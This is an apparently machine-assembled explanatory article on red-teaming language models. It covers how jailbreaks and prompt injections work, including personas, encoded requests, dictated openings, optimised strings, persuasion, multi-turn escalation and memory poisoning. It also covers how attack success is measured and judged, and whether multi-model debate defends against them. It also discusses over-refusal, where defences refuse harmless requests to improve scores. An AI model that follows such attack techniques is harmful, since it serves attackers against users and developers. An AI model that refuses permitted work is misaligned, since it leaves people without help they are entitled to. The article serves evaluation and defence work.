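# Red-team adversarial prompts against language models, and whether defences that use several models help

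## What is a red-team adversarial prompt, and how is a defence scored?

A red-team adversarial prompt is an input that testers write, or generate with a program, to make a language model break its developer's rules. The red team is the people or programs assigned to find such inputs so that the developer can fix the weakness. In a typical test, the team starts with a harmful goal, such as building a phishing website. It disguises the request, sends it to the model under attack (the target model) and records whether the model helps.

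Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Some of these safeguards use more than one model. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. In other designs, a reviewing model judges a prompt or an answer without helping to write it. Any claim that these arrangements protect people depends on a count of failures, which is heavily affected by who counts them and how.

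### How a model learns to refuse

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to choose one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next.

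*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual order of training. In pre-training, the target model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text and picks up a wide range of abilities, some of them harmful. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the target towards answers that the separate model scores highly. Refusal comes mostly from these later stages, which reward the target for declining dangerous requests.

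A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to fulfil them. Refusal is a learned tendency, and an adversarial prompt is a text on which that tendency fails.

### Attacks on a finished model

Adversarial prompts act at inference time, when the trained model is in use, and leave the model itself unchanged. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data, perhaps so that a chosen phrase later turns off the model's refusals. Harmful fine-tuning retrains a finished model until it stops refusing, which requires some control over its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Debate and review act on prompts and answers while the model is in use, so adversarial prompts are the attack they are designed to counter.

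A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt from the user that obtains an answer the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who places an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a résumé telling the employer's screening model to rate it highly. Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any outside documents in a single stream, with no separate channel for commands.

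Writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" differently. Vassilev and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to some attacks typed by the user. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of their NIST report misclassified jailbreaks as prompt injection. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets the model past an explicit safety policy, so one that merely redirects a permitted task does not count.

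Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (its learned parameters) and can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a compliant reply. Many attackers fall in between, and some build a prompt on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one.

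### Two success rates

The attack success rate is the usual score, and two different quantities go by that name. Researchers can average over attempts:

success per attempt = harmful answers obtained ÷ total attempts

Or they can ask how many goals the attacker reached at least once in N attempts:

success per goal = goals with at least one harmful answer ÷ total goals

Suppose an attacker makes five attempts at each of four harmful goals, succeeding once on each of two goals and never on the other two. The success rate is 10% if we count attempts (2 of 20) and 50% if we count goals (2 of 4), and both figures are correct.

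The gap widens as the attacker makes more attempts. If each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a defence halves p from 2% to 1%, the attacker's chance of reaching the goal within 50 attempts falls only from 64% to 39%, and within 392 attempts it stays close to 100%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison of two attacks. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the target's sampling settings, reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the model's weights to build a string of characters that the attacker appends to the request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew eight answers under each of 49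 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. For GCG they drew one answer. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, so the two percentages could not show which attack was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often simply repeating a prompt produces a harmful answer. They sent 160 undisguised prompts from an earlier evaluation to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. The earlier evaluation had reported 31% for a single try at the same prompts, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. Some of the 83% may be error, because the two evaluations used different judges and very random sampling distorts the text being judged. Even so, much of the success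 credited to the jailbreak's design probably came from repeated tries.

An average success rate also doesn't show how success is spread across goals. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed for a fifth of the goals and never for the rest, while attacks on another succeed one time in five for every goal. Both models have a 20% success rate per attempt. After 50 attempts at each goal, the attacker has still reached only 20% of the goals against the first model, but practically all of them against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. As they raised the temperature, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts rose.

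Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions for comparing rates. The quantities behind the rates must be the same kind of thing, and the test must measure them properly. The choice of prompts alone can violate the second condition. In the set of 160 prompts, ten represented forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten closely with the policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something. A defence that refuses such questions gets a better safety score without protecting anyone.

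### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Large tests produce thousands of answers, so the judge is usually a program. The crudest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. In one case from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead wrote a warning to parents. The judge scored the warning as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

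Language models acting as judges make other mistakes. One judged an attack successful when the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hijacked devices, but the reply was about investigating a compromised cryptocurrency wallet. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judging model, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. In their own method, a model reads only the answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. The method then checks whether that reconstruction is closer to the real request than to a set of decoys. This narrowed the range to 12 percentage points, but the method misses some real jailbreaks.

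Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people confirm, and recall is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches. People found about 270 of the answers harmful. That count, combined with each judge's precision and recall, gives the success rate the judge would have reported for the same answers.

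| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, general model | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, general model | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The general models here are small and outdated, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a strong current judge may well do better. Still, the spread is large enough that any success rate that has not been checked against human labels should be treated with caution.

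Using the same judge on both sides of a comparison does not remove the problem. If *a* is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

(share of harmful answers it flags) × *a* + (share of harmless answers it flags) × (1 − *a*)

and both shares can change with the style of the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the harmless answers from one system, and 90% and 30% from the other. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real reversal: a rule-based judge put one attack's success at 24% on the model Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. This matters for debate in particular. Models that have read and criticised one another's drafts may well write differently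 from a model answering alone, and a judge could mistake the change of style for a change in safety, in either direction.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more chances the judge has to count a harmless answer as a success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined Best-of-N, an attack that retries a prompt with small random changes, up to 10,000 times per goal. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack but was the weakest after they corrected for the judge's precision.

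The same study has the largest human-labelled set of the three, with 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. The labellers used a scale from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted 3 and above as harmful. They scored willingness to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. An automated judge had already flagged all of these answers, but the labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful (the paper swaps the percentages beside its two counts). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

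That result understates how well judges perform in everyday use, because the selection removed the plain refusals that most judges get right. The selection also cannot show how much harm the original judge missed. But on several goals nearly all the judges made the same mistake, which is a bad sign for any defence that relies on several reviewing models to catch one another's mistakes.

### Why a toxicity score is not a success rate

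Some studies score answers for toxicity instead. Perspective API, a common scoring service, rates a text from 0 to 1. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten human moderators would call the text toxic, meaning that it contains disrespectful or hostile remarks that may drive others out of a conversation. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) reports that the service was meant to moderate what people write to each other, and that developers only later applied it to language models.

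Toxicity scores measure hostile language, so a polite guide to making a poison can score low. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses toxicity scores to supplement success rates. DeepMath-Zero had relatively low toxicity in every category even though attacks on it succeeded at a higher rate, while DAPO-Qwen-32B was high on both. Toxicity is a reasonable measure when the harm lies in the language itself, as with insults. When the red team is trying to get dangerous help, a drop in toxicity may mean only that the model gives that help more politely.

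### What protection costs

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence's score must also count false alarms, the harmless requests it blocks or refuses. Even a small false-alarm rate matters because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that stops 90 of them and 2% of the rest blocks 1,998 harmless requests, about 22 for each harmful one.

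The answers that do get through may also be worse because they are vaguer, longer or padded with warnings. Mia and colleagues argue that a defence deserves credit only for its gain over the model's own safety training, and that researchers should report that gain together with over-refusal, answer quality, delay and the amount of computing used. When they compared defences on two small models under nine attacks, the benefit depended strongly on the model and the attack, and some defences caused many more refusals, much worse answers or long delays. They also distinguish the ability to refuse plainly worded harmful requests from the ability to resist disguised ones, since a single score can hide the fact that a model refuses nearly all of the first kind but still complies with some of the second.

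### A fair test and a fair opponent

In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of prompts that were not written to beat the particular defence. The test takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it shows how the defence handles existing attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies what the defence blocks, changes the attack in response, and may know how the defence works. The difference is easy to miss because some automated attacks refine a prompt over many rounds using the target's replies. If researchers run such an attack on the undefended model and then replay the finished prompts against the defended system, the test is still static, however sophisticated the prompts, because they were never adjusted in response to the defence.

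The baseline for a multi-model defence should be one good model working alone with the same amount of computation, because beating an undefended model that answers once proves little. If three models answer a prompt and then each revise twice after reading the others' answers, they produce nine answers and also use computation for the reading. With the same computation, a single model could write one answer and revise it eight times (self-revision), reason for longer before answering, or draft nine answers and return the safest. When the debaters differ in quality, a debate can also look protective merely because its best member refuses well without any help.

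## How do red teams produce adversarial prompts, and which kinds succeed?

Red teams pay people to write adversarial prompts, have language models write them, or run programs that search for them. These methods tend to find different weaknesses, so a defence can look strong or weak depending on which method produced the test prompts.

### Prompts written by people

Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its early assistants. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released the 38,961 recorded attacks. The models are long obsolete, but other researchers still reuse the prompts.

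Each worker chatted with an assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of a successful attack. These choices also became training data for a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

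The assistants came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and in four versions:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- the same model with 14 example conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless
- a rejection-sampling version, which drafted 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful
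- a version that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had trained to write replies the preference model scores highly.

The workers did not know which version they were attacking. They found rejection sampling the hardest to beat, and the preference model's scores showed the same result. Rejection sampling is an early case of one model checking another's work, since the preference model only chooses among drafts. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that it did well partly by picking evasive replies, so some of the protection may have come from being less useful.

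According to the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. However, RLHF had trained the models to score well with that same preference model, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The 14 example conversations gave no discernible protection against live attackers, although they had reduced toxic output in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Ganguli and colleagues thought the fixed prompts might have been less adversarial than those the live attackers wrote, a common concern about static tests.

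Reviewers then reread 1,000 of the conversations and tagged each with up to two of 20 topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying. Of these, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes or no, as measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

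The collection has gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused the same template repeatedly because they were paid per task. Nobody asked for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked, but the released data contains no attacks of that kind. The prompts therefore mostly reflect what a few dozen prolific workers thought to try early on, and a defence that blocks them may still be weak against others.

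### Prompts written by models

Writing adversarial prompts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers soon had language models write them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to write questions, sent them to a target chatbot and had a classifier flag the offensive replies. Both the model that wrote the questions and the chatbot were versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

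Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions. The simplest was to ask a model for a list of questions without giving it examples. Half a million such questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The second method added earlier questions to the instructions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the rate without much loss of variety. The third method trained the question-writing model on its own successful questions. It drew offensive replies about as often as the second method, but its questions were less varied.

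The last method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the questioner whenever the classifier rated the reply as offensive. A penalty limited how far the questioner drifted from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The questioner had found one weakness and exploited it thousands of times, so the 40% is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the chatbot had.

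The machine-written questions were also less often offensive than human ones. In a comparable set from paid human attackers, 36% of the questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the simplest method. Perez and colleagues concluded that manual and automatic red teaming complement each other.

Later researchers tried to make the attacks more varied and ran into a second problem. A program rewarded by a classifier may learn to exploit the classifier's errors. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its successes a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans, which the classifier gave a 99% probability of being toxic. Human participants in the study drew no reply that scored above 50%. The paper presents this as a sign of the strength of automatic methods, but some of the difference may come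 from the program's skill at finding classifier errors.

In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), the attacking models tended to leave topics where they rarely succeeded for topics where they succeeded more often. Their average success rate across all attacks will therefore overstate the danger on the topics they abandoned.

Other programs search for a prompt that works on one particular goal. In their catalogue of 116 attacks, Mia and colleagues describe PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal, and TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites and drops the unpromising ones. AutoDAN-Turbo stores the strategies that worked and retrieves them for later attacks. All three need only the target's replies, whereas white-box programs such as GCG use the model's weights to choose each change. Such searches often need many queries or a lot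 of computation, and Mia and colleagues note that the resulting prompts transfer poorly to models with strong safety training.

### Training the attacker and defender together

In all these methods the target stays fixed while the attacker improves. In a conference talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) argued that this is why attackers keep returning to the same few exploits. If the developer trains the target at the same time, each successful attack soon stops working and the attacker has to look for another.

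In Jaques's method, a single model plays both attacker and defender under different system prompts, and each role reasons privately before it writes. A separate reward model scores the result. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything. Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than from RLHF-trained versions of the same models, with 5% more refusals and no loss of general ability. The attacks were also more varied than those from an attacker trained alone, which kept proposing phishing and disinformation campaigns.

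The word "provably" in the title refers to an argument from game theory. The two roles play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium therefore answers every prompt safely, as long as a safe answer to each prompt exists and the reward model identifies it as safe.

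Training is not guaranteed to reach this point. Even the best reported result, a 95% reduction, leaves some harmful answers. The reward model can also make the same mistakes as any other judge, and the defender would then be safe only by the reward model's standard. The method uses several roles only during training, and a single model still answers the user, so it could be combined with debate or review.

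### How developers test deployed models

Developers now combine these sources of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes tests that use single harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive topics, and harmful requests spread over several turns. Other tests plant prompt injections in the content the model processes while writing code, operating a computer or browsing the web. Staff and outside testers also attack the safeguards directly, and the company still employs crowdworkers for adversarial testing. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measured resistance to prompt injection partly with a new benchmark.

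Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Fable, the public version, has additional classifiers that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved both results.

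Resistance to prompt injection has meanwhile improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety tests were in injection robustness, and in September, that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. A new model can therefore get better at ignoring planted instructions while getting slightly worse at refusing a plain harmful request.

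Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes figures from the June system card. Adaptive attackers, given 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded with 0.41% of injections against Fable 5 in coding tasks and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. How reassuring these figures are depends on whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios. If they are shares of attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, at least one of the 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios against Fable 5 and 99% against Opus 4.8. In practice, successes cluster in the weaker scenarios, so the true shares would be lower. If the figures are shares of scenarios, Fable 5 resisted all 200 attempts in more than 99% of them.

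Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, also keep catalogues of known jailbreaks and try them on each new model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, a post from one such programme, reports 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where testing was incomplete because Anthropic suspended access to the model. The decline probably reflects real progress against known attacks, but the attacks are fixed in advance, and developers have had time to train against the older ones.

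The suspension in June 2026 followed a US export-control directive, which 0DIN attributes to a widely shared jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied a public claim to have broken the model, saying it was not a real jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned, a new classifier blocked the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one technique the developer already knew about and does not measure how the classifier handles new ones.

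Stricter classifiers block more harmless requests, and developers adjust this trade-off between releases. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the reduction must come from fewer false alarms. The number of blocks alone does not show whether this is true, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests.

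### Two explanations for why refusal fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the harmful answer becomes the most probable continuation.

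The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but it learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests, such as those written in code, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks and tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming work, half of them adapted from the Ganguli collection, and labelled the answers by hand. An answer counted as harmful if it addressed the request, whether or not the information was accurate. With only 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points of a method's success rate.

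| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Popular persona prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website | 75% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Request hidden among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

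The last row is a success rate per goal, so it is not comparable with the others. Wei and colleagues call the attack in that row adaptive, but each prompt was fixed in advance, not adjusted to a defence. On 317 further requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks, the strongest combination had a success rate of 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to the prompts. When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with a simple greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the ban on refusal phrases, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The prompts were otherwise much the same, so the wording that discouraged refusal must have accounted for most of their success.

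The encoded request, which exploits mismatched generalisation, succeeded only 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and often complied, so its greater ability made it vulnerable to this attack.

Wei and colleagues predicted that training against particular attacks would leave others open. Claude v1.3 already fitted this pattern. It resisted every persona prompt but not encoded ones. It even refused a harmless request inside a persona prompt, which suggests it had learned to react to the persona prompt itself. Newer models show a similar pattern. In CASCADE, a 2026 comparison of defences, fixed personas almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but disguised requests often did.

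*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model blocks individually succeed when combined, and presents its results as support for mismatched generalisation. Combined attacks are weak evidence for that explanation specifically, because a prompt that combines several techniques is unlike the safety training data and also puts more pressure on the model to comply. Either effect could make the attack succeed.

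They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. The fall from 130 working jailbreaks to 11 does not refute this, because Fable 5 has separate classifiers as well as a more capable model, and the count does not separate their effects. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on single harmful requests despite being more capable, as one would expect if capability and refusal can improve separately.

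Neither explanation is precise enough to predict which prompt will work on which model. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they attacked, so their evidence for both was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for particular failures as not well enough understood, and tried to refine the two explanations by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

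### Kinds of attack, and what a second model would see

Ganguli and colleagues sorted prompts by topic, as did Chern and colleagues in the first test of debate on red-team prompts. Sorting them by technique is more useful for judging a multi-model defence, because the technique determines whether a second model is exposed to the same trick. A debater normally receives the user's prompt along with the other models' answers. A reviewing model may receive the prompt, the answer or both.

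#### Assumed personas

The attacker asks the target to play a character who has no rules. Safety training now works quite well against the well-known versions of this attack. A reviewer that receives only the answer never sees the instruction to play the character, so it only has to recognise the harmful content. That content may still look like fiction if the answer stays in character. A debater receives the full role-play prompt and may adopt the role too.

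#### Disguised or reformatted requests

Attackers can disguise a request by encoding it, translating it, using synonyms, breaking it into pieces or presenting it as a programming exercise. If they disguise only the request, the answer is in plain language, so a reviewer can judge it more easily than the target could judge the request. Attackers can also ask for a disguised answer. Wei and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 9% of the time when they encoded only the request, 6% when they encoded only the answer and 34% when they encoded both.

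A small reviewing model saves money but may be unable to read such an exchange at all. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A strong reviewer can read the disguised request, but it may also follow it if its safety training has the same gap as the protected model's.

#### Forced answer styles

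Some attackers dictate the opening of the answer, forbid the usual words of refusal, or demand a format in which a refusal would be awkward. A reviewer that sees only the answer doesn't receive these instructions, so it can object in its own words. An oddly cheerful opening to a dangerous answer may even make the attack easier to notice. Debaters receive the instructions with the prompt, so they may all start under the same constraints. These attacks also distort scores from judges that look for refusal phrases.

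#### Optimised strings

Programs such as GCG produce strings that look like gibberish to a person. A model that reviews prompts can look for these strings, but a model that reviews only answers never receives them. Debate between models is more vulnerable, because a string that works on one model sometimes works on others, and copies of the same model are likely to share the weakness. Looking for gibberish doesn't help against search programs such as PAIR, which write fluent prompts.

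#### Persuasion

An attacker may give the target model a reason to help, for example by claiming to be a researcher or to have permission. This exploits competing objectives, since the story makes helping seem more appropriate. Current models are still vulnerable to this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

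Hiding the prompt from the reviewer is likely to stop more false stories but also cause more false alarms, because the reviewer can't take account of any claim in the prompt, true or false. A nurse asking about lethal doses, or a security engineer testing the company's own network, may have a good reason that appears only in the prompt. Debate adds another danger, because a model that accepts a false story can pass it on to the others as an argument.

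#### Escalation over several turns

An attacker can move from harmless questions to the harmful goal in small steps, or spread the pieces of a request over a conversation. Perez and colleagues saw a simple form of this in 2022, when one offensive reply from the chatbot made further offensive replies more likely. Newer methods, such as two that Mia and colleagues describe, plan the whole conversation. TROJail uses reinforcement learning to reward promising steps as well as the final result. Jigsaw Puzzles splits a harmful question into pieces and has the target model put them together.

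A reviewer that reads one answer at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. It is more likely to notice where the conversation is heading if it reads the whole exchange, but then it also reads the same gradual build-up that misled the target. A model that joins only at the end is at least not committed to earlier answers.

#### Injected instructions

In a prompt injection, the user's request is usually innocent, so a reviewer that checks only that request will pass it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the mixing of commands with data "instruction boundary collapse". Wei's two explanations fit prompt injections less well than jailbreaks, because the model may be allowed to send an email or open a file, and its mistake is to take the order from the wrong source.

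The harm may also never appear in the final answer. An agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, might send out private data and then give the user a correct summary of a web page. Mia and colleagues found that defences could filter the final answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained compromised. In MINJA, one attack they describe, the attacker uses ordinary queries to plant text in the agent's memory, and the agent retrieves it in a later task. To catch such attacks, a second model would need a record of the agent's actions and of where each instruction came from. If that record includes the planted text, the injection also enters the second model's input.

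## How does a debate between models work, and why might it make answers safer?

Researchers first used multi-agent debate to answer mathematics and general knowledge questions more accurately. For safety, the hope is that a model that has complied with an adversarial prompt will withdraw its answer after reading another model's refusal.

### The basic procedure

Many later studies start from the version that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It has four steps:

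1. Each debater answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. A program copies the other debaters' answers into each debater's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. The debaters revise, and the program passes the new answers round again, for a set number of rounds.
4. The system settles on one final answer.

In these experiments the debaters usually ended up agreeing, so choosing the final answer was easy. Later systems often take a majority vote after the final round, or have another model read the debate and choose the answer. That model is also called a judge, although it picks an answer rather than scoring a safety test.

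One of the examples is a school problem about a chest containing 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One debater reached a total of 225 gems by guessing, while the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the other solution, the first debater corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. A round later, it answered 595.

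Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and compared debate with cheaper methods.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One model revising its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote of three | 69.0% | 81.0% | – |
| Debate among three | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

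Each test had only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over voting on the school mathematics test could easily be due to chance. Its lead in arithmetic is much larger. In some debates, every model started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not do.

Du and colleagues also described the debaters as "agreeable", perhaps because their training had rewarded them for pleasing people. Prompts that encouraged the models to favour their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Some groups agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it, so agreement among debaters is not good evidence that they are right.

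### Debates with assigned roles

In the basic version, all debaters have the same instructions. Other designs assign roles, partly to stop the group from agreeing too early. In *iMAD* (2025), an affirmative debater and a negative debater argue over an answer, and a judge states after each round which side it supports. The negative debater's instructions are to disagree "when warranted", so it may also concede.

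*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) encourages disagreement more strongly. One model gives a verdict, and a critic that has read it is encouraged to reach a different one. The first model then makes the final decision. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes panels in which each model has a different expertise or priority, and a courtroom version with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a similar critic and defender to decide whether a finished answer is harmful.

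Assigning different roles to copies of one model can make them disagree when they otherwise wouldn't. But a critic told to disagree will also object to good answers. If the first answer refuses a harmful request, the critic has to argue for complying.

### Debate as a contest

An older proposal with the same name works differently. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted people to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard to check directly. Two models answer the question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, as in Jaques's method.

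Suppose a person asks two models where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The person prefers Bali until the first model says that their passport won't arrive in time. The second model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the models have narrowed the dispute to one point that is easy to check.

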